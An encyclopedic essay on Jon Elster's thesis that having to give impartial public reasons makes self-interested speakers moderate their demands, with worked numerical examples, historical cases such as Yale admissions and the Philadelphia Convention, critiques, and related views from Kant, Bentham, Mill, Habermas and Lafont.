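# The civilizing force of hypocrisy: whether public justification restrains the powerful

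## The claim that voiced justifications restrain the people who voice them

"The civilizing force of hypocrisy" is the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster's phrase for an effect he expects wherever self-interested people have to argue publicly for what they want. They must put their case in impartial terms, and in doing so they end up asking for less. The idea belongs to the study of deliberative democracy, the branch of political theory that looks to public argument, as well as votes and bargains, for good decisions. It applies equally to anyone who holds power over others and feels some need to explain how they use it.

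Elster's idea is one answer to an old worry that respectable reasons are easy to find. A ruler with clever, obedient advisers can decide first and then have them find a precedent or principle that fits. AI systems that draft arguments on request give almost anyone such advisers. Elster himself has supplied some of the best support for the worry. In a book on wage bargaining, he estimated that the plausible-sounding norms available to a group that wants a larger share run "well into three figures", and he repeated the passage in a note to his later article *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997). He also cited Tocqueville's description there of the American politician, who works out where his interest lies and who shares it, and only then looks for a doctrine to put at the head of the new association. If a diligent adviser can nearly always find a reason after the decision is made, a duty to give reasons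 seems to be no restraint.

The claim is that a voiced reason restrains the speaker because other people can use it too. An order can cover a single case, but a reason covers every case that resembles the first, and sooner or later it will favor someone other than the speaker. Listeners can then repeat her words back to her.

Suppose the manager of a hospital ward has to decide which nurses, herself included, get Christmas off. She worked last Christmas, and she announces that whoever did so has first claim on the holiday this year. She may sincerely believe in taking turns and would have applied the rule even if it had put her on shift. She may have deceived herself, wanting the week off first and thinking of the rule afterward. In that case she now finds the rule plainly fair, but would have found seniority just as fair if it had given her the week. Or she may be cynical and have picked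 the rule because she expected the others to accept it. Her colleagues hear the same reason in each case and cannot tell what her motive is. By next December, her motive hardly matters. A nurse who worked this Christmas will cite the manager's rule to ask for the week off, and the manager will have to work or offer a new principle to people who remember the old one.

Keeping up a pretense is a burden that plain bullies avoid. Elster quotes a remark by Somerset Maugham, which he could not trace to its source, that nobody can practice hypocrisy at spare moments because it is "a full-time occupation".

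### Reasons, audiences and publicity

Hypocrisy here means professing a principle one does not hold, or does not follow, in order to look better to others. The cynical manager is a hypocrite from the start, while the sincere one becomes a hypocrite only if she keeps praising the rule and dodges her turn. Rationalization, a broader term, means giving a reason for a choice made on other grounds, whether or not the speaker believes the reason. The self-deceived manager therefore rationalizes too, though she is not yet a hypocrite.

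In *Alchemies of the Mind*, Elster calls the deception of others misrepresentation and the deception of oneself transmutation, and he argues that both affect what people choose to do. In his view, people who did not deceive themselves or others about their motives would act differently, because there are limits to what people can pass off, to themselves or to others. A justification may contradict an earlier one, for example, or suit its author too well. He also grants that one kind of deception can turn into the other. Linda Babcock and colleagues, whose work on pay negotiations he cites, raised the possibility that negotiators who pick comparisons for tactical reasons forget having done so and come to see them as fair. If Babcock and her colleagues are right, a cynical manager may become a self-deceived one within months.

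A public justification is a reason for a decision, stated to people who can judge it. Publicity means that the decision and the reasons for it are open to outside view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes actual publicity from hypothetical publicity, which concerns whether a principle could withstand exposure. It also gives the philosopher David Luban's scale of three degrees: general knowledge, where each person knows or could find out; mutual knowledge, where each also knows that the others know; and critical debate, where people actively discuss what they know. Hypothetical publicity belongs mostly to the philosophy of public reason, the norm that those in power should justify themselves in terms that citizens of differing beliefs could accept. Elster's effect needs actual publicity, and probably more than the lowest degree of it. A leave policy filed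 in a cabinet that any nurse may open helps a nurse less than one the whole ward heard together, because when everyone heard the policy, she can count on her colleagues to see at once that the manager is going back on her word.

The audience is the people who hear a justification and can penalize the speaker for a bad or broken one. Nurses who hear the rule but cannot effectively complain, resign or show displeasure are not an audience in this sense. The penalty may be a lost vote, a lawsuit or just a reputation for evasiveness, provided the speaker minds having one. Elster adds that nobody gains by faking a principle in front of people who are convinced that everyone always fakes. Hypocrisy is therefore worthwhile only if some people are sincere and others know it.

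### From homage to concessions

The observation that hypocrites concede something is much older than deliberative theory. François de La Rochefoucauld (1613–1680), a French nobleman who wrote epigrams about the motives behind polite conduct, said in number 218 of his *Maxims* that hypocrisy is a homage that vice pays to virtue. English translators have mostly kept "homage", from "a Sort of Homage" in 1694 onward, though the quotation site WIST also lists a 1957 version that has "tribute". The difference matters here because homage is a show of respect, after which a person can carry on as before, whereas tribute requires giving something up.

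The maxim on its own supports only the weaker reading. By pretending to be good, the hypocrite admits that goodness deserves admiration, but he may not have to give anything up. Elster makes the stronger claim that he does. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of an essay first published in English ten years earlier, holds that arguing, above all in public debate, keeps the powerful from using their bargaining power to the full. The impartial argument that serves them best is one that dilutes their own interest and makes some room for the interests of the weak. He concludes that the resulting decisions are fairer on average, and he calls this effect the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

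Elster's claim is about averages, and he called his remarks speculative, perhaps too speculative for some readers. He also allowed exceptions, such as a group that is justly entitled to its advantages but may end up with less than it deserves after an impartial argument.

### Words, decisions and motives

An audience might affect what people say, what they decide, and what they come to want. Discussions of this subject often conflate these effects, though each can occur without leading to the next. If the ward manager talks of taking turns when she would otherwise have said that she was tired and wanted a rest, the audience has affected her words. If she works the following Christmas because a colleague held her to the rule, it has affected a decision. If a few years later she offers to cover the holiday when nobody has asked, her motives have changed.

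Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, criticized the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that politics should aim at rational agreement, and found two premises in it. The first is that some arguments are impossible to make in public. Nobody can tell an assembly to adopt a plan just because it is good for him. Elster thought that this shows only that speakers have to pay lip service to the common good. The theory therefore also depends on a second premise, that people who keep praising the common good will eventually come to care about it. He compared this with Pascal's advice to unbelievers who want faith, which was to behave as believers do until they believe. La Rochefoucauld's maxim 119 is a less cheerful version of the same thought, that people get so used to disguising themselves from others that they end up disguised from themselves.

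People tend to bring their opinions into line with their statements because the mismatch is uncomfortable, but Elster did not trust this explanation for such a conversion. A person who changes what she wants in order to escape discomfort has not been persuaded of anything, and Elster doubted that preferences formed this way are really her own. Defenders of the view would have to argue instead that a speaker who uses the language of reason encounters reasons, some of which turn out to be good.

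In the later essay, Elster considers a possibility between lip service and conversion. He assumes that the people arguing are rational and care only about their own interest or their group's, so any good that comes of arguing must come from a change in their decisions, while their motives stay the same. He admits that the assumption is unrealistic, partly because politicians often do believe what it suits them to believe. Tocqueville thought that parties were less insincere than their critics supposed, since they were good at forming brief convictions to match their interests of the moment. The assumption is still useful for testing the claim, because if an audience can extract concessions from entirely selfish people, we can ask whether a ruler's words restrained him without first settling whether he meant them.

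The separation also determines what a given piece of evidence can establish. Transcripts and minutes record words. If speakers talk about the public interest in open session and about their own constituents behind closed doors, the audience has changed their vocabulary, but the vote might have been the same either way. Learning about decisions requires outcomes and some idea of what the same people would have decided if nobody could have asked them why. An experimenter can get this by requiring only half the participants to explain themselves. A historian who finds a government giving way after an opponent quoted its own declarations has to guess what it would have done otherwise, and governments that give way usually have several reasons.

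Motives are the hardest to study. The best evidence would be how people act once they no longer have an audience, and even that needs interpretation. In *Comments on Elster* (2009), the law professor Louis Michael Seidman asked whether anyone can separate the interests, passions and reasons on which Elster's analysis depends. Even advocates of deliberation tend to claim little about its effect on motives. According to openDemocracy's *The purpose of deliberative democracy*, deliberation will not suddenly make self-centered citizens public-spirited, but most people are more likely to take a broad view where the process values moral argument, though this also depends on how well informed, equal and open-minded they are to begin with.

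### Justifications that license and conceal

On a rival view, having to justify themselves makes people behave worse, because a good reason either hides what they are doing or lets them do it with a clear conscience.

Some of Elster's own examples fit this view rather well. In the 1920s Yale University wanted to admit fewer Jewish students, but a scandal had recently broken at Harvard, and Yale's officials did not want to post open quotas. They adopted geographic diversity as a goal in its own right, intending it to cut admissions from the New York area, where many Jewish applicants lived. Dan Oren, whose history of Jews at Yale is Elster's source, explained that the policy was hard to attack because it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee as much as it could hurt an atheist from New York. Fear of public reaction changed what Yale said and blunted the policy slightly, since the applicant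 from Milwaukee might now get in. It also led the university to a method of exclusion that critics could not easily hold it accountable for.

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey, as Elster reports, has described a similar maneuver in legislatures. In his account, lawmakers write private deals in the language of the public interest because this makes it harder for voters and rival groups to find out what a law really does, so the lawmakers lose less support than they would for a bill that stated its purpose openly.

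Voicing a justification can license the speaker to pursue self-interest. Elster made this point in 1986 against the hope that public argument would purge people of selfish desires. There are usually many ways to promote the common good, and each brings an extra benefit to some particular group. The group comes to prefer the arrangement that gives it the extra benefit, then adopts a theory of how society works on which only that arrangement will do. Elster's example was the economic doctrine of the early Reagan administration, though he did not accuse its supporters of lying. Social scientists disagree so widely that a sincere person can find a respectable theory for almost any policy that benefits him, and he may then push for it harder than he would have dared to on grounds of interest alone.

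Much of the disagreement between the two views is about what the powerful would do if they had no reason to offer. Elster compares arguing with bargaining, where the strong simply use their strength, and by that standard any concession to impartiality is a gain. A ward manager who would have taken Christmas off anyway does less damage if she has to announce a rule first. But another manager might have been too embarrassed to put herself ahead of her staff, and takes the week off only because she has found a rule to justify it. The same demand for reasons could therefore restrain some powerful people and embolden others.

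## Elster's argument that self-interested speakers must give ground

An audience doesn't restrain a speaker who can always find a respectable reason for taking everything he wants, so Elster has to show that such a speaker would usually do better by asking for less. Elster assumes that speakers are selfish, so they give ground only out of calculation. He made the argument most fully in his 1995 essay "Strategic Uses of Argument", and later named the two constraints on which it rests in *Alchemies of the Mind*.

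### Threats, promises and reasons

People who need to reach an agreement can bargain or argue. Bargaining, in Elster's sense, is an exchange of threats and promises, and a threat works only if the other side finds it credible. Arguing is an attempt to persuade people with reasons, and listeners judge a reason by whether it is valid, whoever offers it. Elster took the idea of credibility from the economist Thomas Schelling and the idea of validity from Habermas. On Habermas's account, someone who sincerely wants to reach an understanding claims that what he says is true, that it is morally right, and that he means it. Someone who only wants to win therefore has to appear to meet the same standards.

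Most real decisions mix arguing and bargaining. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) adds voting as a further method and gives examples of such mixtures. Jurors who must be unanimous are supposed only to argue, but one who minds the delay less than the others has bargaining power because he can hold out. In wage talks, the two sides bargain, but they also spend much of their time arguing about the firm's finances and how productive its workers are, because these are questions of fact that they cannot bargain over.

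Speakers can also disguise one kind of talk as the other. A bargainer may restate a threat as a warning, by which Elster means a prediction about something outside the speaker's control. For example, a union leader may say that he will be unable to stop his members from walking out if the firm refuses. The managers may suspect that he could stop them, but he probably knows the members' mood better than the managers do. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which drafted the United States Constitution, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally to take them by the hand. Gouverneur Morris replied with talk of the sword and the gallows. Bedford then recast his threat as a prediction, saying he had meant only that foreign powers would see an advantage in stepping in, and another delegate, Hugh Williamson,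 defended Morris in much the same way.

In the other kind of disguise, a speaker presents a self-interested demand as the application of a principle, which Elster calls an impartial equivalent of the interest. He expects a general benefit only from this disguise. Restating threats as warnings mostly shifts power toward whoever can do it. A union leader can warn of unruly members, but managers cannot present a lockout as beyond their control, and Elster sees no reason to think the resulting settlements would be fairer. He also thinks the practice is dangerous, because a leader who stirs up his followers to make his warnings true may be unable to calm them again. A principle is different because it has consequences for other people's claims as well as the speaker's.

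### A principle that fits, but not too well

Elster requires little of an impartial argument. It must not treat people differently just because of their sex, race or occupation, or because of where or when they live, and any difference in treatment must rest on a property that anyone might have. Many principles meet this standard, including counting everyone's welfare equally, respecting everyone's rights, and distributing goods by need, merit, contribution, equal shares or lottery. At Philadelphia, delegates who wanted Senate seats in proportion to population appealed to fairness to individuals, while delegates who wanted the same number for each state appealed to fairness to states. In a text for the Collège de France, Elster describes the ideal of impartiality as too indeterminate by itself.

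Suppose that a group wants policy A because it would gain from it. The group can look for an impartial argument for A or, if there is none, for something close to A. Elster thinks that it is usually a mistake to pick the argument that fits the group's interest most closely, because an argument that suits its users too well makes other people suspicious.

Elster's example is a tax cut for all the rich and only the rich. The rich can argue impartially that the benefits will eventually reach everyone, including the poor. That argument could be correct, but it is probably not their best one, because a cut for some of the rich and some of the less well off would be more likely to be accepted. A cut for only the poorest would also have a good chance, but the rich would gain nothing from it. Their best proposal gives up enough of their interest for others to accept it while still benefiting them.

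In the 2007 book, Elster describes the best policy as one that deviates "somewhat (but not too much)" from the one that perfectly matches the speaker's interest. He concludes that having to disguise one's ultimate aim may change which policy one supports. The rich man's ultimate aim is still his own money, but he now backs a different tax bill.

Marxists had similarly argued that capitalists as a class are best served by a state that does not grant them everything they want at the moment. Elster was unconvinced, because nobody had described a mechanism that would make a class give up the right amount of its immediate interest. An individual speaker needs no special mechanism, since he can lower his demand when he sees that people distrust him.

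Voting rights are a less tidy example. Many societies have limited the vote to property owners. Madison told the Philadelphia delegates that strict property qualifications for the Senate would protect the people against themselves, rather than the rich against the people. Elster finds such arguments suspect because they match the interest of the rich so closely. A literacy test was easier to defend because literacy was closely but imperfectly related to wealth, and at various times Americans used such tests to keep Black or Catholic citizens out of politics. Supporters of literacy tests for immigrants, given in the immigrants' native languages, usually talked about selecting people on individual merit. In Elster's account, however, upper-class nativists wanted to keep out central and southeastern Europeans, who were often illiterate, while labor feared that unskilled newcomers would push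 wages down.

Compared with an open ban, an honestly run literacy test looks like a large concession, because it would have admitted literate people whom the nativists would rather have turned back. But if the nativists could never have passed an open ban, the test let them exclude people they would otherwise have had to accept.

Yale's use of geographic diversity to limit Jewish admissions raises the same difficulty. Elster treats the policy as a milder, and so more acceptable, substitute for a racial criterion. The policy matched the officials' aim only loosely, which was a concession by the university but also protected it. Measuring the concession would require comparing the number of Jewish students Yale admitted with the number it would have admitted under an open quota, and Elster doesn't give these figures. His evidence is only about why the officials gave up the rule that would have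 matched their aim exactly.

### Why a selfish person would argue at all

A selfish speaker could bargain or call for an immediate vote instead of arguing. Elster gives five reasons why such a speaker might argue anyway, and acknowledges there may be others.

People often back down before someone who seems to be acting on principle and looks ready to accept a loss rather than compromise. They may do so even when they have something at stake. Appearing principled is thus a way of committing oneself in advance, and Elster expects it to appeal most to those with little bargaining power. He remarks that the strong bargain while the weak argue from principle. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that argument will restrain the powerful, because it suggests that they are the least likely to need to argue.

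The other reasons also apply to strong speakers. Macey's lawmakers wanted to keep their private deals hard to detect. A faction may also need votes from people who have no stake in the matter. Elster borrows, as a crude approximation, the political scientist Calvin Jillson's claim that people respond to impartial arguments if and only if their own interests are not involved. If so, each side in a dispute will argue impartially to win over the undecided. The undecided may know that both sides are selfish and still find one argument better than the other. They may not even mind if the speaker used the opposite principle the week before, because Elster says a speaker must be consistent to fool people but not to persuade them.

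A social norm may also keep speakers from being openly selfish. The sociologist James Coleman observed that members of an assembly seem reluctant to mention their own interests and sometimes disapprove when others do. He attributed this to a norm against taking positions that one cannot justify by their benefit to the group, and thought the norm had developed because it served everyone's interest. Elster accepts that the norm exists but denies that self-interest can explain it, though he thinks a selfish member might obey it to avoid punishment.

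Elster's remaining reason came from the legal scholar Stephen Bundy. A dominant party that imposes its will may humiliate its opponents, who might then do something destructive rather than give in. If it offers an impartial argument instead, they can yield without losing face. Elster found some support for this in experiments by Werner Güth and colleagues on ultimatum bargaining, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing.

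Purely self-interested speakers may be "forced or induced" to use impartial language, in Elster's phrase, which Damele quotes in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*. Coleman's norm would force them, while the hope of winning over neutral listeners would induce them. The difference matters in practice because a ruler who needs no votes lacks that inducement and will feel forced only if somebody can punish him.

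All five reasons depend on listeners who believe that some people are sincere but cannot be sure which ones. Lawmakers gain nothing by giving impartial reasons for a private deal unless the public wants such reasons. The norm against selfish arguments also cannot rest on fear alone. In a note to *Alchemies of the Mind*, Elster considers a selfish listener, B, who has to decide whether to punish A. If this happens in public, B can expect somebody to punish him for letting A off, so he has a selfish reason to punish A. But the same question arises about whoever would punish B, and Elster holds that the people who impose the sanctions must ultimately do so for disinterested reasons.

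Elster suggested that a few sincerely impartial people might lead selfish speakers to behave as if they were impartial too. The economist David Kreps and colleagues had proved, under rather artificial assumptions, that a few people disposed to cooperate can lead many others to behave as if they were cooperative. In a note, Elster called his own suggestion pure speculation and said he did not know whether a comparable proof was possible, though he thought a small multiplier effect needed no proof. The number of sincere people probably matters less than whether anyone pays attention to them. A ruler whose courtiers all treat every stated reason as a pretext will not choose his reasons more carefully because one clerk is sincere.

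### Fairer outcomes, with no clear gain in efficiency

In Elster's account, argument improves decisions in some ways but not all. Bargaining can be wasteful. The parties may hide their real preferences and settle for a deal that both like less than another they could have had. They may also fail to reach a mutually beneficial deal because neither can believe the other's promises, or because they have committed to incompatible positions. Elster thought self-interested argument would avoid the problem of hidden preferences and suffer less from the problem of promises that can't be believed. But if both sides have taken a stand on principle, neither may be able to back down.

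Public argument can also lead to deadlock, because politicians need to look different from their opponents even when they agree with them. If one side tries to avoid this by moving closer to the other, the result may be a false consensus on a policy that neither side thinks best, as Tocqueville observed. Elster concluded that neither method is clearly more efficient.

Elster claims only that argument makes decisions fairer on average, because the weak get more than they would from a contest of threats. To call this fairer, one must assume that the strong did not deserve their advantage. Elster believed that most unequal starting positions owe more to luck or unjust exploitation than to hard work, saving or risk-taking, but he admitted that he could not prove this and was relying on a rough impression of historical tendencies. A reader who thinks that most advantages are earned could accept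 his account of concessions and still consider the results less fair.

In one of Elster's examples from the Philadelphia Convention, some delegates openly tried to tilt the Constitution in favor of the original states, at the expense of those that would join later. Nobody at the Convention represented the people who would live in the new states, so no faction was there to bargain for them. The impartial arguments for giving new states equal influence still won. Elster uses the case to suggest that the norm against selfish reasons should be stronger in a constitutional assembly than in an ordinary legislature, where rival groups can hold each other in check. The case fits his claim well, but some delegates may have sincerely believed in equal treatment or had interests of their own in the West, and we cannot tell from one outcome how much the arguments contributed.

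### The imperfection constraint in numbers

In 1997, Elster explained more generally why people cannot offer just any justification. They face a penalty if others, or they themselves, see that their reasons are too blatantly self-serving (the imperfection constraint) or contradict one another (the consistency constraint). Elster quotes Pascal on men so afraid of favoring themselves that they became unjust in the opposite direction. Pascal wrote that the surest way to lose a perfectly good case before such men was to get their close relatives to recommend it.

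Elster needs these constraints because speakers have so many principles to choose from, and having to give a reason restrains a speaker only if some reasons are worse for him than others. He put the number of principles available in wage bargaining in three figures, so he thought that only a "particularly unfortunate or inept group" would fail to find a norm that justified a larger share.

A made-up example shows how the imperfection constraint might work. Suppose a selfish speaker can claim any share x of what he wants, from 0 to 1. His audience accepts the claim with probability 1 − sx, or 0 if that is negative, where s is its level of suspicion. If it refuses, he gets nothing. His expected gain is therefore x(1 − sx), which is highest at x = 1/(2s), or at x = 1 if 1/(2s) is greater than 1.

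| Suspicion (s) | Best claim | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (everything) | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 (everything) | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |

When suspicion, s, is 1, the speaker asks for half of what he wants, because the audience would certainly refuse a claim for all of it. When s is 2, he asks for a quarter. When s is 0.5 or less, he asks for everything, because he does better that way even if the audience refuses him as much as half the time. Mild suspicion can thus reduce what a selfish speaker can expect to get without making him more moderate. When s is 1, he can therefore improve his position either by halving his demand, as Elster expects, or by finding a more convincing argument that lowers suspicion to 0.5 and then demanding everything.

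The example also helps explain Elster's remark that the strong prefer to bargain, because suspicion restrains a speaker less when he needs others' agreement less. Suppose a speaker who is refused can still take a share b without anyone's consent. His best claim is now halfway between b and 1/s, the point at which refusal becomes certain, again with a limit of 1. With s at 1, a speaker who can seize 0.4 should claim 0.7 rather than 0.5, and one who can seize everything should claim everything. With s at 2, the audience refuses any claim of half or more, so a speaker who can seize 0.6 has no reason to ask.

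Real audiences do not follow a formula, and whether people moderate their claims in this way is an empirical question. In another note, Elster proposed an experiment to test it. Researchers would offer participants several maxims of fairness and see whether they chose one that fitted their interest perfectly or only moderately well. To study self-deception separately, the researchers could say that they would divide the money according to the average of everyone's proposals and, untruthfully, that nobody would know who had chosen which maxim. Participants who believed this would have no audience to worry about, so s would be 0 and selfish participants should pick the perfect fit. If they still chose the moderate maxim, the likely reason would be that they did not want to look greedy to themselves.

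### The consistency constraint in numbers

A speaker who satisfies the first audience may have trouble with a later one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he can choose between two principles. A broad one would gain him 10 now, because it appeals to many people, but he would lose 6 if a later case arose in which it favored someone else and he honored it. A narrow one, tailored to the present case, would gain him only 7 but lead to no later loss. If he broke his word, he would lose 8 through damage to his reputation.

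If he thinks the later case has a 20% chance of coming up, the broad principle is worth 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 to him, more than the 7 he gets from the narrow one. He adopts the broad principle, and if the case does come up he honors it, since losing 6 is better than losing 8. If he is sure the case will come up, the broad principle is worth only 4, so he picks the narrow one. The two are worth the same when the chance is 50%.

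So the principle binds only a speaker who thought it would probably not work against him later. A speaker with perfect foresight would never commit himself to a principle that did. But he too gives something up, because he settles for a gain of 7 when the broad principle would have brought him 10 at first. In the ward manager's case, a clever manager who expected to want every Christmas off would avoid announcing that whoever worked last Christmas has first claim to the day off. She would have to say something like "just this once", which her colleagues would probably like less.

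All of this depends on the cost of breaking one's word. If it is only 2, the speaker should choose the broad principle even when he is certain that the later case will come. He gains 10, loses 2 by breaking the principle, and is left with 8, which is more than the narrow principle would have given him. With these figures, the broad principle is the better choice whenever the cost is below 3, however likely the later case. If the cost is between 3 and 6, a speaker who is sure he will be tested should not adopt the broad principle, but if he has adopted it, he will still break it when the test comes. He will keep his word only if the cost is above 6.

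*Explaining Social Behavior* and the earlier essay both treat the selfish speaker as worried mainly about exposure and sanctions. *The function of hypocrisy norms* (2025) describes a reaction to inconsistency that is harder to explain by the audience's interests or principles. After a scandal over a public figure's part in a gay orgy, his harshest critics were people on the left who generally saw nothing wrong with sex between consenting adults. They objected to the gap between what he had said and what he had done. One scandal is little evidence, but if the pattern is common, speakers have more to fear than Elster's argument requires, because people may punish someone for betraying a principle they themselves reject.

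Elster's own point about neutral listeners counts against the consistency constraint. If undecided members of an assembly only want to know which argument is better, they have little reason to care that the speaker argued the opposite last week, so breaking his word could do him almost no harm. The constraint therefore works best where people must decide whether to trust the speaker, and much less well where they only have to judge his case.

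### Doubts about the argument

Elster had raised some of the difficulties himself in 1986, in *The Market and the Forum*, where several of his objections to Habermas also apply to his later, more modest claim. An especially damaging one is that a group can pick whichever theory of society makes its favored policy look like the only way to serve the common good. The imperfection constraint works only if listeners can see how well a proposal suits the person making it. A group with a respectable economic theory can admit that it would benefit and reply that no other policy would work. In the tax example, it would say that only a cut for the rich can make the economy grow. Listeners who cannot judge the theory may well give it the benefit of the doubt, particularly if the speakers have come to believe it themselves. In the numerical example, a good theory lowers s.

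Elster also warned that a little discussion can be worse than none if it leads some people but not others to align themselves with the common good. He compared this with the economists' theory of the second best, which holds that when several conditions of an ideal arrangement are missing, supplying one of them may make matters worse. A union that moderates its demands because it has to defend them in public could lose badly to an employer who still relies on threats. Elster noted that if politics requires a great deal of participation, the people who stay involved will come disproportionately from the privileged, and some of them will be there because they want power. He said he largely sympathized with the view he was criticizing and wanted to find the points that needed strengthening.

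Seidman's reply to the 1997 article uses the two constraints to question the distinction between motives. If selfish speakers must avoid reasons that suit them too well, and must then stick to the reasons they give, their outward behavior will often match that of impartial people. Seidman suggests that a positivist, who cares only about what can be observed or measured, might think the difference between interest and reason hardly matters. Those who mainly want powerful people to behave better could welcome this, since they would get the behavior whatever the motive. But it makes Elster's theory difficult to test on historical records, because a moderate proposal from a selfish speaker who has trimmed his demand would read the same as one from a moderate who has trimmed nothing.

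The pressure to give ground also harms sincere speakers, because listeners who distrust every argument that suits the speaker will distrust the honest ones too. A poor man who asks for help for the poor would benefit from it himself, so he may have to ask for less than he deserves in order to seem disinterested.

In *Explicating Social Action*, the political scientist Eriksen (2009) makes a more basic objection. Elster's hypocrites could not deceive anyone without binding norms. Yet in Elster's explanations, only a person's beliefs and desires cause him to act, and following a norm for its own sake does not count as rational. Eriksen finds it paradoxical that only private desires can bring about an outcome if only public reasons can justify it. Elster's speakers respect norms because they fear damage to their reputation or self-image, and Eriksen asks where norms get the power to cause that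 damage.

Eriksen thinks there is a simpler explanation of why people leave their interests out of public debate. My interest in something gives you no reason to let me have it, so anyone who wants to convince others, hypocrite or not, has to offer a reason that could count for them too. A speaker's silence about his interests is therefore not proof that he is manipulating us.

Elster can answer part of this, since his theory requires some people to be sincerely impartial. In *Explaining Social Behavior* he says that argument cannot always be disguised interest, because then nobody would be taken in by it. He adds that people with different information can change one another's minds about what would serve the public good. But he does not explain what moves the sincere people, and here Eriksen's criticism seems right. It does less to weaken the prediction that selfish speakers will make concessions,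 because that prediction requires only that sincere people exist and that speakers care how those people react.

Eriksen also accuses Elster of inferring people's motives from the benefits they received. Elster wrote that the real motive of those who advocated literacy tests was prejudice or group interest. Eriksen replies that many property owners probably believed that property and education made people more independent and better judges of the common good. He adds that prejudice cannot be a strategy, because a prejudiced person means what she says. He compares Elster's inference to functionalist explanation, which explains a practice by its useful effects and which Elster has criticized for much of his career.

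The suspicious audience in the tax example makes the same inference when it distrusts the proposal because the rich would gain by it. This may be a sensible precaution for people who cannot check a claim, but Eriksen would rather they looked at the argument. He notes that a government might require immigrants to learn the national language before they become citizens out of national interest or prejudice, or out of a legitimate wish that citizens understand the law. Instead of guessing at the motive, one can ask whether the government treats all immigrant communities alike, whether existing citizens could pass the test, and whether immigrants need it to integrate. If existing citizens would fail the test, the government has to make it easier or find another reason, even if its motives were good.

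## Public reason and the duty to justify power

Eriksen's questions about a language test would embarrass a government only if its critics and supporters shared some idea of what counts as a good reason. Political philosophers have proposed stricter standards for a good reason than Elster's. One of the simplest, from Immanuel Kant, is whether you could announce your plan and still carry it out.

### Kant's test and the ruler who passes it

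In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant holds that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. If I have to hide my maxim because everyone would oppose me on hearing it, he thinks they could only be opposing me because it threatens them all with injustice.

In one of Kant's examples, a small state divides the territory of a large one, and the large state believes that it may annex its neighbor to join up its land. If it announced this, other small states would unite against it or rival powers would compete for the same territory, so Kant concludes that the maxim is illegitimate. He says the same of a ruler's belief that he may break a treaty whenever the safety of his state requires it, because nobody who knew this would make an alliance with him.

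Kant saw that a maxim that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes need not be just, because "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". His discussion of rebellion illustrates how serious this limitation is. He grants that a people does a tyrant no injustice by deposing him, yet he finds rebellion illegitimate. He argues that people founding a state could not openly reserve a right to revolt, since a chief whom they could lawfully coerce would not be a chief. The ruler, meanwhile, can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt, because his power is irresistible and he loses nothing by announcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity points out that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims he can therefore get past the test. The same would be true of a small group with lasting control of advanced AI.

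The entry also describes a case in which the test condemns an innocent plan. Police who plan to raid a local mafia cannot announce the date, because the suspects would flee. They can pass the test by stating their maxim more generally, as a policy of keeping raid dates secret, which they can announce without harm. But schemers can do this too. Suppose judges really aim to keep the peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then obey more readily. The judges cannot announce this, but they could announce that officials may sometimes pursue one legitimate goal under the name of another. Kant never says how general a maxim should be, so the test excludes too much or too little depending on who phrases the maxim.

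Luban suggests amending the test so that a plan's failure under publicity is a sign of injustice only when the people who would stop it have at least partly good moral grounds. A small state's wish to survive is such a ground, unlike the mafia's wish to avoid arrest. This seems right, but we must then know which objections are good before we can use the test.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected the link between secrecy and injustice. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by the happiness they produce, and he thought some exceptions to the rule against lying might do good only as long as few people knew of them. He added that the doctrine permitting such secrecy should itself stay fairly secret. Even if he was right about some cases, his view is convenient for a ruler who counts himself among the enlightened few.

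### Bentham on who is watching

A person can apply Kant's test alone by imagining an announcement, but the English jurist Jeremy Bentham wanted actual publicity. He wrote that "Secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy" (quoted on WIST) and thought that regular governments should not rely on it. According to Novak (2025), Bentham believed that public debates compel members of parliament to do their duty, and that this earns them the people's trust and consent to the laws. In his later constitutional writings, he gave the job of scrutinizing officials to what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal, the public acting as an unofficial court.

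Bentham did not want publicity everywhere, however. He called an influence on someone's conduct tutelary if it favored the greater number of people and seductive if it favored the smaller. Public debate exposes a member of parliament to tutelary influence, but a public vote could expose a poor tenant to seductive influence if his landlord wanted a particular result. Bentham therefore generally preferred secret ballots in elections.

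John Stuart Mill came to the opposite conclusion in 1861. He thought voting was a public duty that should be performed in front of the people it affected, including those, such as women, who could not vote. He accepted that secrecy was better where voters were practically slaves, but he thought that in England the power to coerce voters was declining and voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger. Bentham and Mill could agree that people adjust their conduct to those who can make them suffer for it, but they disagreed about who those people would be.

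The dispute matters for Elster's effect because speakers adjust to what their audience wants. A legislator who votes openly answers to his voters, but also to lobbyists, who can now check that he has kept his side of a bargain. Publicity therefore helps the weak only if enough of the audience judges the speaker by standards that protect them.

### Habermas and Rawls on which reasons count

Habermas tries to find those standards in argument itself. Listeners may challenge a speaker's claims to truth, rightness and sincerity, and "the force of the better argument", as he calls it, should decide the matter. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, explains how he separates the questions of whether a political decision is just, whether it is efficient, and whether it is good for the particular community making it. Each question needs its own kind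 of argument. The rich in Elster's tax example may prove that their tax cut will make the economy grow, but this does not answer the complaint that it is unfair.

Lafont then asks why the people bound by a decision should hear the reasons for it. If only the right answer mattered, a panel of wise experts could meet in private. Under her condition of mutual justifiability, the people who must comply with a decision also have to be able to see that it is correct. Their agreement is enough only if it rests on reasons they can see. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom she cites, hold that citizens owe one another justifications for the laws they jointly impose. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* illustrates this duty with a decision to go to war, which nobody seriously proposed to settle by a referendum or by trading favors among legislators.

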